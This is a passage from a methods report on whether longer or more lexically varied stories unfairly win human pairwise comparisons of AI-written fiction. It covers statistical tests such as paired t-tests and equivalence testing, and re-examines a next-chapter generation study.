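A rank correlation of 0.178 can be roughly converted to a win rate for comparison. If lengths and ratings followed bell-shaped distributions, the longer of two randomly chosen stories would have the higher rating about 56% of the time. That corresponds to an L of 6 points, well below the Reddit figure.

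The true effect of length could be larger or smaller. The model was told to write 100 to 200 words at most stages, to resemble the human contributions, and this narrow range leaves little room for length to matter. But the correlation pools human and AI stories, and raters gave the all-AI stories an average of 5.10 for creativity and the all-human ones 4.35. If the AI stories were also longer, part of the correlation would reflect who wrote them. The 427 stories are also not independent, since as many as three can be versions of the same story.

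Li and colleagues also report that "diversity" was unrelated to length, with a correlation of −0.004. They used a language model's numerical representations to measure how far a story's meaning is from that of other stories written for the same prompt under the same conditions. This captures variety across stories rather than varied wording within one. They compared diversity with length to decide whether it needed adjusting and did not test whether raters preferred it, so the result has no bearing on whether readers like varied wording.

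### Side-by-side choices between chatbot answers

Good recent evidence on how people choose between two texts shown together comes from outside fiction. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators compared 2,205 pairs of chatbot answers in seven languages. The tasks were general questions, conversational requests and, in English, some news summaries. Annotators chose the better answer in each pair, or declared a tie, for each of relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality.

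Annotators preferred the longer answer in 60.2% of comparisons, averaged over all five criteria and all seven languages. On safety, 94.6% of judgments were ties and the longer answer's share was 51.0%, so ties evidently count as half. Including safety pulls the average towards 50%. For overall quality, the criterion closest to what most story evaluations measure, annotators preferred the longer answer 67.8% of the time.

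The preference for longer answers depended heavily on the question annotators were asked, even when the texts were the same. In English, the longer answer's share was 60.9% when the question was about overall quality but only 49.9% when it was about naturalness, or which answer seemed more human. Anyone who asks separate questions about a story's plot, characters and language should therefore not expect one value of L to fit them all.

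The longer answer's share for overall quality also varied by language, from 58.3% in Norwegian to 86.7% in Hindi. The high share in Hindi may reflect a preference for GPT-4o-mini's writing rather than for length. Outside English, GPT-4o-mini wrote the longest answers on average in every language. In Hindi it averaged 298 words, while the other four models averaged between 120 and 207. If annotators liked its Hindi for other reasons, they would appear to like length. Mikhailov and colleagues warn that length and content vary together in their data, and that differences between the subsets can't be attributed to language alone.

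A longer answer to a practical question is less likely to leave out something the user needs. Longer stories may lack this advantage because a story prompt rarely has a list of points to cover, so the figures for answers may be too high for fiction.

Borrowing an estimate from research on language models as judges is also risky, because ten of the twelve judge models in PRIMEAPE preferred longer answers more often than the annotators did. On overall quality, judges and people chose the longer answer almost equally often when the two lengths differed by less than 25%. When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, the judges chose the longer one 9.1 points more often than people did.

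### An older study in which shorter stories scored higher

Readers don't always favour the longer text. Xie, Cohn and Lau (2023), in *The Next Chapter*, compared an early version of GPT-3 with smaller models and human writers. They ran the experiment in 2022, and its models are now of historical interest only. One part of it used news stories written from a headline, where GPT-3 rarely managed more than 150 words whatever the instructions. Crowd workers and a separate panel of university volunteers rated the stories from 1 to 5:

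| Writer | Average words | Coherence (crowd) | Interest (crowd) | Interest (volunteers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 147 | 4.52 | 3.20 | 3.45 |
| BART | 374 | 3.37 | 2.17 | 2.57 |
| ProGen | 396 | 3.32 | 2.28 | 2.52 |
| Human | 499 | 4.10 | 3.72 | 3.22 |

GPT-3's stories were the shortest and scored highest for coherence, and Xie and colleagues suggest that they may have been easier to read. That is plausible, since a story of 147 words has less room for mistakes. But GPT-3 was also far more capable than BART or ProGen, and when the researchers checked ten of its news stories by hand, seven drew on real events and reproduced most of the details accurately. The comparison shows that a more capable model can score higher with much shorter stories, but not that readers would have liked BART's stories more at 147 words.

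The comparison with human writers is less one-sided. Crowd workers found the long human stories significantly more interesting than GPT-3's short ones, though they rated them less coherent. The volunteers, who read stories from a different set of headlines, rated GPT-3's slightly more interesting, but not significantly so. Each group had only 20 headlines, too few for a firm conclusion about interest. The coherence scores do suggest one way L could become negative. If a system's stories become less coherent as they go on, readers will find more mistakes in the longer ones.

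### Varied vocabulary and varied ideas

The same study gives some evidence on varied wording. For fiction prompts from r/WritingPrompts, Xie and colleagues measured the share of distinct three-word sequences in each story. A lower share means more repetition.

| Writer | Average words | Distinct trigrams | Interest (crowd) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 121 | 69.6% | 3.47 |
| BART | 129 | 77.5% | 1.87 |
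| ProGen | 137 | 77.2% | 1.98 |
| HINT | 119 | 33.9% | 1.77 |
| Human | 150 | 83.7% | 2.97 |

HINT, a smaller model that got stuck in loops, had the most repetitive stories and the lowest rating. The other ratings don't track repetition. BART's and ProGen's stories were less repetitive than GPT-3's but scored far lower because they made little sense. Length can't explain GPT-3's greater repetition, since its stories were slightly shorter and shorter texts tend to repeat less. The human stories are a poor comparison because the researchers had cut them to ten sentences, often removing the ending.

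Severe repetition seems to put readers off, but once repetition is low enough, other qualities matter much more. *From Image Captioning to Visual Storytelling* (2025) compares systems that write stories to accompany pictures. One system led on most of the lexical measures and another repeated words least, but the paper also cautions that the longest or least repetitive stories are not necessarily the best.

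Psychologists have also studied what predicts the creativity ratings people give to short narratives. Johnson, Kaufman and colleagues (2022), in *Divergent semantic integration (DSI)*, proposed that creative stories connect ideas that are far apart in meaning. Their measure represents each word of a story as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then averages the distance between all pairs of words. A story about posting a letter to a grandmother scores low because letters, families and post offices often occur together. The score is higher if the grandmother writes to an alien species to prevent a war.

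Across more than 3,500 narratives, the best version of this measure explained up to 72% of the variation in human creativity ratings, and it did equally well for expert and non-expert raters. The 72% figure is the best result among many writing tasks, but it still shows a strong relationship for a measure computed from text alone.

This is evidence that readers like varied ideas, which the unique-word share measures poorly. Replacing the second "lamp" in a story with "lantern" raises the unique-word share but should hardly change the distance between ideas, because the two words mean nearly the same thing. A story that repeats a few plain words can still bring together a lighthouse, a divorce and a chess tournament. So even when two systems have equal unique-word shares, readers may prefer one for its wider range of ideas, which most people would consider a difference in quality rather than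 a bias.

*How to predict creativity ratings from written narratives* (Passaro, Haim and Stella, 2026) comes closer to measuring vocabulary. It uses 1,029 of the narratives Johnson and colleagues collected, so it isn't independent evidence. Each story is four to six sentences long and was written in at most four minutes using three required words. Passaro and colleagues turned each story into a network of its distinct content words, linking words that are close together in the grammar of a sentence. They then tried to predict each story's average creativity score from four raters using a five-point scale.

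Features of the network's structure predicted the scores with an average error of 0.591 points, compared with 0.711 for features describing the story's emotions. One of the structural features is the number of distinct content words, which averaged about 25 per story. That number rises when a writer uses a wider vocabulary or simply writes more, and in a five-sentence story, length may be the main cause. So the result could reflect a taste for length, for varied wording or for the way a story links its ideas.

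The people who scored these narratives were also instructed to consider how vivid and emotive each one was and how creatively it used the required words. Readers asked which of two stories they would rather continue might weigh these qualities differently.

### Unusual phrases

*Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of unusual phrasing, which is distinct from varied vocabulary. The researchers asked 26 professional writers to read passages of about 400 words closely. Half of the main set came from fiction in the *New Yorker*, and two open language models wrote the other half. The writers judged individual expressions, typically a clause or phrase, rather than whole stories. An expression counted as creative only if they judged that it made sense alone, fitted its context and was original.

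Saakyan and colleagues compared these 8,618 judgments with a measure of n-gram novelty, where an n-gram is a sequence of n words. An expression scored high if its word sequences were rare or absent in trillions of tokens of training text. The unseen-trigram share instead compares a story with the material the model received.

Novel expressions were more likely to be judged creative. A rise of one standard deviation in novelty went with 1.96 times the odds, which would turn a 5% chance of being judged creative into about 9%. Even in the most novel quarter of expressions, about 91% of the judgments were not "creative", but this partly reflects how rare creative expressions are overall. The writers marked only 7% of all expressions as original.

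The measure also misses phrases whose effect depends on context. About a quarter of the creative expressions had below-average novelty. One writer praised one of these, "Even when you're here, you're not here", for conveying a narrator's emotional distance, though its words are very common.

The most useful result for comparing models is that more novel expressions suited their context less often in model-written passages. In human-written passages, novelty made no difference. For the larger of the two models, an increase of one standard deviation in novelty cut an expression's odds of fitting by more than a third. A small follow-up with GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 found the same trend, but it was not statistically significant. In one passage, GPT-5 wrote that a character "said the morning blessings in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". A story can score high for unseen wording because it has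 many phrases like this, so a high score may count for or against it.

Saakyan and colleagues also tested whether novelty predicts which of two whole passages people prefer. They used two existing sets of preferences and had GPT-5 count the original and the ill-fitting expressions in each passage, relative to its length. They found:

| Readers | Odds ratio for original expressions | Odds ratio for ill-fitting expressions |
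|---|---|---|
| Three expert writers | 1.88 | No clear effect |
| Crowd of chatbot users | 1.24 (borderline) | 0.77 |

An odds ratio above 1 means that readers tended to choose the passage with more of these expressions. Experts favoured originality, and the crowd may have slightly favoured it too. The crowd also tended to reject passages with more phrases that seemed out of place.

This does not prove that ordinary readers want plainer prose, because the two groups read different texts. The experts compared human and model imitations of famous authors, so original phrasing may partly have shown them which passage a person wrote. The crowd compared one model's writing with another's. GPT-5 was also poor at finding the expressions that professional writers considered out of place, so it is somewhat unclear what the crowd was objecting to. Fein and colleagues noticed "strange diction" in some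 of the Reddit stories that lost, which fits the idea that lay readers dislike odd wording, but they read only 50 pairs and did not count how often it happened.

Writing can be both plain and varied, because a writer can avoid odd phrases and still use a wide range of ordinary words. In the French chatbot votes, one standard deviation more variety, on the measure corrected for length, raised the win rate in an otherwise even contest from 50% to 54%.

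### Choosing a starting estimate

The length results are easier to compare as the share of pairs in which people preferred the longer text:

| Source | Texts and readers | Longer text preferred | Implied L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Human, AI and mixed stories; lay raters | About 56% (converted) | 6 points |
| Mikhailov and colleagues, English | Chatbot answers, overall quality; trained annotators | 61% | 11 points |
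| Fein and colleagues | Human-written stories; Reddit voters | 65% | 15 points |
| Mikhailov and colleagues, all languages | Chatbot answers, overall quality; trained annotators | 68% | 18 points |

These studies consistently found a preference for longer texts, but none changed a text's length while keeping its quality fixed. The figures in the last column therefore also reflect whatever else made the longer texts better. Separating the effect of length from that of quality requires an experiment, like the one in which Yang and colleagues reversed which legal draft was longer.

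For model-written stories of up to about 1,500 words, 6 to 15 points is a reasonable starting range. I expect the true figure to be closer to 6 when both systems write competently and at similar lengths, because the higher figures come from chatbot answers and from human authors who chose their own lengths.

 

That range is enough to judge many results. If system A's story is longer in 70% of pairs and shorter in the other 30%, length adds between 2.4 and 6 points to A's win rate, which is too little to explain a 60% win rate. If A's story is longer in every pair, length adds between 6 and 15 points and could fully explain a 60% win rate. Even then, a 70% win rate would leave at least 5 points for other differences between the systems.

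There is much less evidence for stories above 1,500 words. The Agents' Room versions with writing agents won with much longer stories, but they also produced those stories differently from the plain systems, so their success can't be attributed to length. At that length, fatigue and lost plot threads could shrink L or reverse it, so an evaluator comparing whole chapters should allow for a negative value.

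The safest starting assumption is that varied wording has a small effect on readers' preferences, which could be positive or negative. The French votes suggest a gain of about 4 points per standard deviation, but they were on chatbot answers rather than stories. In the GPT-3 study, the more varied of the small models lost badly to a less varied but more coherent one. The main exception is a panel of professional writers, whose choices give some reason to expect original phrasing to help a story.

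## Comparing system averages: a worked case

Gurung and Lapata reported all four surface measures alongside human preferences, and concluded that neither length nor varied wording had swayed their annotators. Their averages make length a poor explanation for some of the wins, but can't show whether annotators like long chapters. The statistical test they used to claim that the systems were similar also can't establish similarity.

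### The task and the four systems

The task is to write the next chapter of a novel. Each prompt contains a sketch of the whole plot, a summary of the earlier chapters, notes on the three main characters, the previous chapter in full and a synopsis of the chapter to write. The synopsis is about 7% as long as the real chapter, so it gives a rough outline of events and the model has to invent most of the detail. Gurung and Lapata built these prompts from 30 novels published in or after 2024, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. They kept four novels for testing, which gave them 181 test chapters.

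They compared four systems, all based on a version of the open language model Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters:

- Base writes the chapter directly from the prompt.
- SFT, short for supervised fine-tuning, does the same after extra training on real next chapters from other novels.
- Base-Reasoning first reasons about the prompt and writes a plan, then writes the chapter from the prompt and the plan. It has no extra training.
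- RL-Trained works like Base-Reasoning, but its planner has gone through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good outputs.

The reward for a plan depended on how much easier it made the real next chapter to predict. Gurung and Lapata measured this with perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability. A plan received no reward if it lowered the chapter's perplexity by less than 0.05%, the full reward if it lowered it by at least 2%, and a partial reward in between.

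Only SFT changes the model that writes the prose. Base, Base-Reasoning and RL-Trained all use the same untrained writer and differ only in whether it receives a plan, and which one. Their chapters are therefore unlikely to differ much in length or vocabulary, even though the planners' own texts differ greatly. Only 30% of the trigrams in RL-Trained's reasoning were absent from the prompt, compared with 61% for Base-Reasoning, but in the finished chapters the figures were 77.2% and 77.5%. A follow-up paper, *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, 2025), found that training with this reward also made the reasoning repetitive and full of generic writing advice. The surface measures of the chapters do not capture this.

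Gurung and Lapata kept each generated chapter between 0.5 and 1.5 times the length of the real one, in tokens, so two chapters for the same prompt could still differ threefold in length. They also cut off anything after an end-of-chapter marker, and cut chapters that had started to loop. A chapter counted as looping if a line of more than ten words occurred three times, a 20-word chunk occurred ten times, or a 20-word chunk with nine or fewer distinct words occurred twice. These rules applied to every system but changed almost nothing except SFT's chapters.

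For the human comparisons, Gurung and Lapata picked five chapters at random from each of the four test novels and had every system write all 20. Four systems make six pairings, and one annotator judged each pair of chapters, for 120 judgments. The annotators worked in creative writing and came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. For each comparison, they read the story information and the two continuations, which took about half an hour. Gurung and Lapata kept only annotators who spent enough time on the task and explained their choices in reasonable detail.

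### The measures and the preferences

The surface measures came out as follows:

| System | Words | Unique words | Unseen trigrams | ROUGE-L F1 | ROUGE-L precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1,486.5 | 32.7% | 77.8% | 0.10 | 0.286 |
| SFT | 1,278.1 | 23.7% | 53.8% | 0.09 | 0.308 |
| Base-Reasoning | 1,568.0 | 31.8% | 77.5% | 0.11 | 0.282 |
| RL-Trained | 1,479.5 | 33.2% | 77.2% | 0.11 | 0.306 |

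Gurung and Lapata give each overall preference as a percentage with ties in the total and again without them, which is enough to recover the counts:

| Comparison | Won | Lost | Tied | Win rate without ties | Win rate, tie as half a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Trained against Base | 13 | 4 | 3 | 76.5% | 72.5% |
| RL-Trained against Base-Reasoning | 11 | 6 | 3 | 64.7% | 62.5% |
| Base-Reasoning against Base | 12 | 6 | 2 | 66.7% | 65.0% |
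| Base against SFT | 17 | 3 | 0 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Base-Reasoning against SFT | 15 | 3 | 2 | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| RL-Trained against SFT | 18 | 2 | 0 | 90.0% | 90.0% |

They acknowledge that SFT's chapters were shorter and less varied. For each measure they also ran a one-way analysis of variance (ANOVA), which tests whether the averages of several groups differ by more than chance would produce. Only ROUGE-L precision differed significantly. They apparently left SFT out, since its unique-word share is so far below the rest that including it should have made that measure significant too. From the ANOVA results they concluded that annotators "were not biased towards longer/more varied stories" and judged the content instead.

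### What similar averages can rule out

The average chapter lengths of RL-Trained and Base differ by only 7 words in nearly 1,500, but RL-Trained won 72.5% of the time, 22.5 points above an even split. Even if RL-Trained's chapter had been longer in all 20 pairs, L, the gain from being the longer text, would have to be 22.5 points for length to explain the whole result, and the studies of readers' taste suggested 6 to 15. RL-Trained's chapters would also have had to be slightly longer in nearly every pair and much shorter in one or two for the averages to come out nearly equal. It is possible, but unlikely, that length explains the whole result.

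Length is an even worse explanation for RL-Trained's win over Base-Reasoning, whose chapters were 88 words longer on average. If Base-Reasoning usually wrote the longer chapter and annotators prefer longer chapters, then length worked against RL-Trained, and the 62.5% understates its advantage at equal length.

The result for Base-Reasoning against Base is less clear, because the winner's chapters were also longer, by 82 words on average. If its chapter was longer in 70% of the pairs, length would have added between 2.4 and 6 points to its 65% win rate. That effect isn't negligible, but it would leave unexplained most of the 15 points by which the win rate exceeds 50%.

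Varied wording probably doesn't explain any of these three results. The largest gap in unique-word share is 1.4 points, between RL-Trained and Base-Reasoning, and part of it arises because RL-Trained's chapters are shorter. Under Heaps' law with β = 0.75, RL-Trained's share would fall from 33.2% to about 32.7% if its chapters were as long as Base-Reasoning's. The remaining gap is about 14 distinct words in a 1,568-word chapter, which a reader would hardly notice. Base-Reasoning also beat Base despite having a slightly lower unique-word share.

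The annotators may still have preferred longer stories. Across all six comparisons, the system with the higher average word count won 72 of the 110 votes that weren't ties, or 65%. Without the SFT comparisons, it won only 22 of 52, or 42%. The percentages differ so much because SFT's stories were the shortest on average and the least popular. Neither percentage is an estimate of length bias, because estimating it requires the lengths of both stories and the vote for each pair.

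### The comparisons with SFT

SFT's chapters were 200 to 290 words shorter than its rivals' chapters, and their wording was much less varied. They lost 80% to 90% of the time, counting ties as half. Readers may have preferred longer chapters, disliked repetition, or disliked something else that was wrong with SFT's chapters. Any of these would explain the losses, so the averages can't distinguish between them.

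Length probably wasn't the only reason readers preferred the chapters by SFT's rivals. If SFT's chapter had been the shorter one in every pair and L were 15 points, length would have given its rivals a win rate of 65%. Their actual win rates were 15 to 25 points higher.

Repetition is the obvious candidate. SFT's chapters are shorter, which should raise their share of unique words, so length can't explain why that share is low. By Heaps' law, Base would have about 34% unique words at SFT's length, so SFT's 23.7% is slightly further behind than the table suggests. Multiplying average length by average unique-word share gives roughly 300 distinct words in an SFT chapter and 490 in a Base chapter. SFT was this repetitive even after Gurung and Lapata had cut off the worst loops. It also reused far more of its prompt, with about 590 shared trigrams per chapter compared with 330 to 350 for the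 other systems.

The cutting also complicates the word counts. Under the rules, a chapter ended where it began to loop, so repetition made SFT's chapters shorter and probably left some without an ending. If an annotator rejected a chapter because it stopped mid-scene, that choice would look like a preference for length. Adjusting for length would then remove part of the penalty for repetition, which few people would call bias. There is little doubt that SFT wrote worse chapters, but its losses provide almost no evidence about whether annotators favour long ones.

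### Why a non-significant ANOVA doesn't show equal lengths

For K systems with n chapters each, a one-way ANOVA computes

F = [n × Σ(system average − overall average)² / (K − 1)] / (average variance within a system)

The result is significant if F is well above 1, meaning the systems' averages are further apart than the variation among chapters would normally produce. A small F can mean that the systems are alike, or that chapters vary too much for the test to detect a difference.

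Chapter lengths in this study vary a lot. Across the 30 novels, the real next chapters averaged 2,499 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,459, and the generated chapters had to be 0.5 to 1.5 times as long as the real ones. If the generated lengths varied in the same proportion, their standard deviation would be about 870 words. Suppose they varied somewhat less, with a standard deviation of 600 words. If the averages for Base, Base-Reasoning and RL-Trained come from the 20 chapters that people judged, F for word count is about 0.13, below the 3.2 needed for significance. If they come from all 181 test chapters, F is about 1.2 and the threshold is 3.0. In both cases, the differences in average word count would not be significant, even though Base-Reasoning wrote 6% more than RL-Trained.

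With 20 chapters per system and the same standard deviation, a test comparing two systems would detect a true difference of 300 words, a fifth of a chapter, only about a third of the time. In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, a review of statistical practice, Patra and Jha (2026) warn against treating a non-significant result as evidence of no difference, since the study may have been too small to detect one.

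The mistake is common in other fields. In *A common misapplication of statistical inference*, Sassenhagen and Alday (2016) looked at how researchers who study language in the brain check that two sets of words match on, say, length or frequency. In 58 of 86 recent articles from one journal that reported such known characteristics of their materials or participants, the researchers ran a significance test on these characteristics, and in 47 of those they treated a non-significant result as proof that the sets matched. Sassenhagen and Alday point out that such tests often miss even moderate differences with about 20 items per condition, the number of chapters Gurung and Lapata's annotators judged, and that with very large sets the tests detect differences too small to matter.

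Sassenhagen and Alday also have a more basic objection. A significance test uses a sample to draw conclusions about a larger population, but researchers don't need to infer anything about a larger population from an experiment's materials. The same is true of the 20 pairs of chapters here. If the question is whether length could have influenced those votes, a p-value adds nothing, because the evaluator has every length and can report the average difference, its spread and how often each system's chapter was longer.

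A test does make sense for a broader claim, for example that RL-Trained and Base would also write chapters of similar length for other novels. But the test should account for the pairing and be able to support the conclusion that the lengths are similar.

### Using the pairs

One-way ANOVA treats each system's chapters as a separate group, as if the systems had worked from different prompts. In fact they all wrote the same chapters, and a prompt whose real chapter is long will tend to get a long chapter from every system. A paired test removes this shared variation by looking only at the difference within each prompt. Here is an invented example with six chapters:

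| Chapter | Words from A | Words from B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 600 | 100 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 880 | 120 |
| 3 | 1,300 | 1,220 | 80 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 1,460 | 140 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 1,940 | 60 |
| 6 | 2,400 | 2,300 | 100 |
| Average | 1,500 | 1,400 | 100 |

With the pairing ignored, the 100-word difference is tiny beside standard deviations of about 630 and 640 words. ANOVA gives F = 0.07 and p = 0.79, which many papers would report as "no significant difference in length". The paired test divides the average difference d̄ by its standard error, where s is the standard deviation of the differences:

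t = d̄ / (s / √n) = 100 / (28.3 / √6) = 8.7

This gives p < 0.001. A's story was longer than B's for every prompt, so an annotator with even a slight preference for longer stories would have favoured A in all six pairs, and the ANOVA would not have shown that length was the reason.

The same thing could have happened in the next-chapter study. Suppose the difference in length between two systems' chapters for the same prompt has a standard deviation of 250 words. With all 181 test chapters, the 88-word gap between Base-Reasoning and RL-Trained would give t = 4.8, which is clearly significant, while the ANOVA on the same chapters gives an F of only 1.2. To compare three or more systems at once, the evaluator can use a repeated-measures ANOVA, which also removes the variation between prompts.

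### Testing for equivalence

A paired test is better at finding a difference, but failing to find one still doesn't show that the systems are alike. Showing that requires an equivalence test, which assumes that the systems differ by a meaningful amount unless the evidence is strong enough to reject that assumption.

The usual method is called TOST, for two one-sided tests, and goes back to the statisticians Schuirmann and Westlake, who worked on comparisons between drugs. The evaluator first chooses a margin Δ, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. One test then asks whether the true difference is above −Δ, and the other whether it is below +Δ. For paired chapters, with SE = s / √n, the two statistics are

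t₁ = (d̄ + Δ) / SE and t₂ = (d̄ − Δ) / SE

The systems count as equivalent if t₁ is above the one-sided 5% critical value and t₂ is below the negative of that value. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −Δ and +Δ. *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* gives the version for two unpaired groups, which has the same form but uses a standard error based on both groups' variances.

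In the six-chapter example, the 90% interval runs from 77 to 123 words, so A and B are equivalent if the margin is 150 words but not if it is 100. With the wider margin, the systems are equivalent even though the difference is statistically significant, because A writes more than B but by less than the evaluator cares about. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* points out that a difference test and an equivalence test can both succeed, both fail, or give different results.

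Applied to the next-chapter averages, with the assumed standard deviation of 250 words and a margin of 100, TOST would give these 90% intervals:

| Difference in average words | If n = 20 | If n = 181 |
|---|---|---|
| RL-Trained minus Base | −104 to 90 | −38 to 24 |
| Base-Reasoning minus Base | −15 to 178 | 51 to 112 |
| Base-Reasoning minus RL-Trained | −8 to 185 | 58 to 119 |

Only RL-Trained and Base would count as equivalent, and only with all 181 chapters. With only 20, even a gap of 7 words would not pass. Evaluators can usually measure the larger number, because extra chapters take no annotator time.

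The result depends heavily on the margin. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017), a primer for psychologists, bases it on the smallest effect of interest, and Patra and Jha add that researchers should fix it in advance. The study of brain cells derived its margin from the sample size and target error rates. This method gives the test a reasonable chance of passing, but the margin widens as the number of chapters falls. With 20 chapters per system, a 5% error rate and 80% power, the margin would be 0.93 standard deviations. If chapter lengths have a standard deviation of 600 words, that is about 555 words, and a system could write over a third more than its rival and still count as equivalent.

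Even a well-chosen margin on average length can miss a difference that affects preferences. A and B pass with a margin of 150 words, although A wrote more every time. If annotators respond mainly to which chapter is longer and not by how much, the evaluator should instead set the margin on the share of pairs in which A is longer minus the share in which it is shorter. For example, someone who expects L to be no more than 15 points, and doesn't mind if length moves the win rate by up to 3 points, can accept a difference between −0.2 and 0.2. In a set of 20 judged pairs, that allows a split of 12 to 8 but not 13 to 7, which the evaluator can check by counting. Showing that the balance would hold for new prompts takes about 70 prompts, even if the observed split is exactly even.

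### Which text was the ROUGE-L reference?

ROUGE-L precision was the only measure with a significant ANOVA, and its meaning depends on the reference text. Gurung and Lapata say in their table caption that the reference was the real next chapter. But in an appendix they attribute the higher precision of SFT and RL-Trained to these systems taking more text from the story information. That explanation makes sense only if the story information was the reference.

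The published numbers can help to settle this. Combining the formulas for precision and F1 gives the length m of the reference from the length n of the generated text:

m = n × (2 × precision / F1 − 1)

For Base, this gives 1,486.5 × (2 × 0.286 / 0.10 − 1), or about 7,000 words. Because F1 is rounded to two decimals, the result could be from 6,600 to 7,500. For the other three systems, the result is between 6,500 and 7,500.

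In the test set, the real chapters averaged 2,963 tokens and the prompts 7,018. A token is usually a little shorter than a word, so these averages are very roughly 2,200 and 5,300 words. Neither length matches exactly, but the prompt's is much closer. We should expect some mismatch because the formula holds for each chapter but not necessarily for averages over many chapters.

The limit on chapter length allows a check that works on averages. If every generated chapter was at least half as long as the real one, then each chapter's F1 against the real chapter was at least two-thirds of its precision, and the same holds for the averages. Base's average F1 would then have been at least 0.19, but it was 0.10. The limit was in tokens, not words, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

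Gurung and Lapata also computed precision against each part of the story information separately. Base scored highest against the previous chapter, at 0.207. Real next chapters are about as long as previous ones, so 0.286 would be surprisingly high if the reference were a single chapter. That score is easier to explain if the reference was all the story information together, because a longer reference has more words to match.

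Most likely, the caption is wrong and the reference was the story information. This is an inference from rounded averages, and Gurung and Lapata may instead have used different references for F1 and precision. The choice of reference matters because RL-Trained's reward was meant to bring its chapters closer to the real ones, and reusing the prompt doesn't show that it did.

Annotators could see the story information, so they could have noticed if one continuation stayed closer to it, but the difference is small. Multiplying precision by length gives about 453 matching words for RL-Trained and 425 for Base, a difference of 28 in a chapter of nearly 1,500 words. Base-Reasoning has 442, so its lower precision comes largely from its longer chapters. RL-Trained doesn't seem to copy many more phrases either, since it shares about 337 trigrams with the prompt and Base shares about 330. SFT has the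 highest precision but the fewest matching words, about 394, because its chapters are the shortest.

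## Testing for bias pair by pair

Average lengths can't show whether the longer story in a pair tends to win, so the evaluator has to put the individual votes in a table with one row per judgment. Each row should record the prompt, the annotator, which story appeared first on the screen, which story won, and the word count and lexical diversity of both stories. A team that has run a pairwise evaluation already has the votes and the texts, so it doesn't need to collect anything new.

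The evaluator then computes how much the two stories in each pair differ in length and diversity, counts how often the longer story wins, splits one system's wins by whether its story was longer, and fits a regression on length, diversity and system together.

The log ratio ln(words in A's story / words in B's story) works well as a measure of the difference in length. It is zero when the lengths are equal, and 1,000 words against 500 gets the same value (0.69) as 2,000 against 1,000. For diversity, the evaluator can subtract B's MATTR from A's. The raw unique-word share is a poor choice because it largely duplicates the length measure. If both systems followed Heaps' law exactly, with the same vocabulary, the log ratio of their shares would be β − 1 times the log ratio of their lengths, and no regression could separate the two effects.

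### How often the longer story wins

Here is an invented comparison with 100 pairs, one annotator per pair, no ties and no pairs of equal length:

| | Pairs | A wins | B wins | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's story is longer | 60 | 42 | 18 | 70% |
| A's story is shorter | 40 | 23 | 17 | 57.5% |
| All pairs | 100 | 65 | 35 | 65% |

The longer story won 42 times when A wrote it and 17 times when B did, so the longer-wins rate is 59%. In real data, a tie counts as half a win, and pairs of equal length are excluded. The 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 69%, so the result is barely compatible with annotators who don't care about length.

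Even a precise longer-wins rate can mislead. In this example, A is the better system and also writes the longer story more often, so some long stories won because A wrote them. The additive model from the start of the report gives the size of this effect:

longer-wins rate = 50% + L + Q × (share of pairs where A is longer − share where A is shorter)

The next step will show that L is 6.25 points and Q is 13.75 here. The bracketed term is 0.2, so A's quality adds 2.75 points to the longer-wins rate. Attributing all 9 points above 50% to length would overstate its effect by nearly half.

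The error can also go the other way. If A had the same Q and L but wrote the longer story in only 20% of pairs, the longer-wins rate would be 48%, and annotators who like long stories would seem to prefer short ones.

### Splitting one system's wins by length

Looking at only one system's wins removes this problem. A won 70% of the time when its story was longer and 57.5% when it was shorter. L is half the 12.5-point difference, or 6.25 points. The length-balanced win rate is the average of the two rates, 63.75%, which A would get if its story were longer as often as it was shorter. A's raw win rate was 65%, so length accounts for 1.25 points of its 15-point lead over an even split.

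With 100 pairs, the estimate of L is very rough. The standard error of the 12.5-point difference is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 60 + 0.575 × 0.425 / 40) = 9.8 points

which gives a 95% interval of about −7 to +32 points. L could therefore be anywhere from −3 to +16. These annotators may slightly prefer shorter stories, or they may like long ones as much as Reddit's voters seem to.

The estimate of how much length contributed to A's win is much more precise. That contribution is L times the bracket, and with a bracket of 0.2 it lies between −0.7 and +3.2 points. Even if length contributed 3.2 points, nearly 12 points of A's lead would remain. So a study far too small to measure length bias can still show that length didn't determine which system won, provided each system wrote the longer story in a similar number of pairs.

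The evaluator can repeat both steps for varied wording by replacing "longer" with "more varied". Splitting by both features at once makes four groups, and with 100 pairs, some groups may contain only a dozen stories.

### How many pairs the test needs

Suppose the true longer-wins rate is p. To have an 80% chance of detecting that it differs from 50%, at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about

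n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

pairs. For the range of L that earlier studies suggest, with two systems that write the longer story equally often, this gives:

| True L | Longer-wins rate | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 56% | 543 |
| 10 points | 60% | 194 |
| 15 points | 65% | 85 |

The split test needs about the same number when A's story is longer in half the pairs. Many story evaluations are much smaller. The next-chapter study used 20 pairs for each comparison, so the longer story would have to win at least 15 times for a significant result. If its true win rate were 60%, that would happen only about 13% of the time, so a non-significant length test on 20 votes is very weak evidence against a length bias.

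### A null result with 500 pairs

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Rubric Curriculum RL*. They trained a small language model to write fiction by rewarding it for winning comparisons with its other attempts, and added new judging criteria as training went on. Three annotators then each compared 500 of its stories with stories by the untrained model. They preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time.

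To check for length bias, Motwani and colleagues compared the trained model's win rates for its longer and shorter stories. The difference was about one standard error below zero (z = −1.01), slightly in favour of the shorter stories. They concluded that annotators "did not systematically prefer longer or shorter responses".

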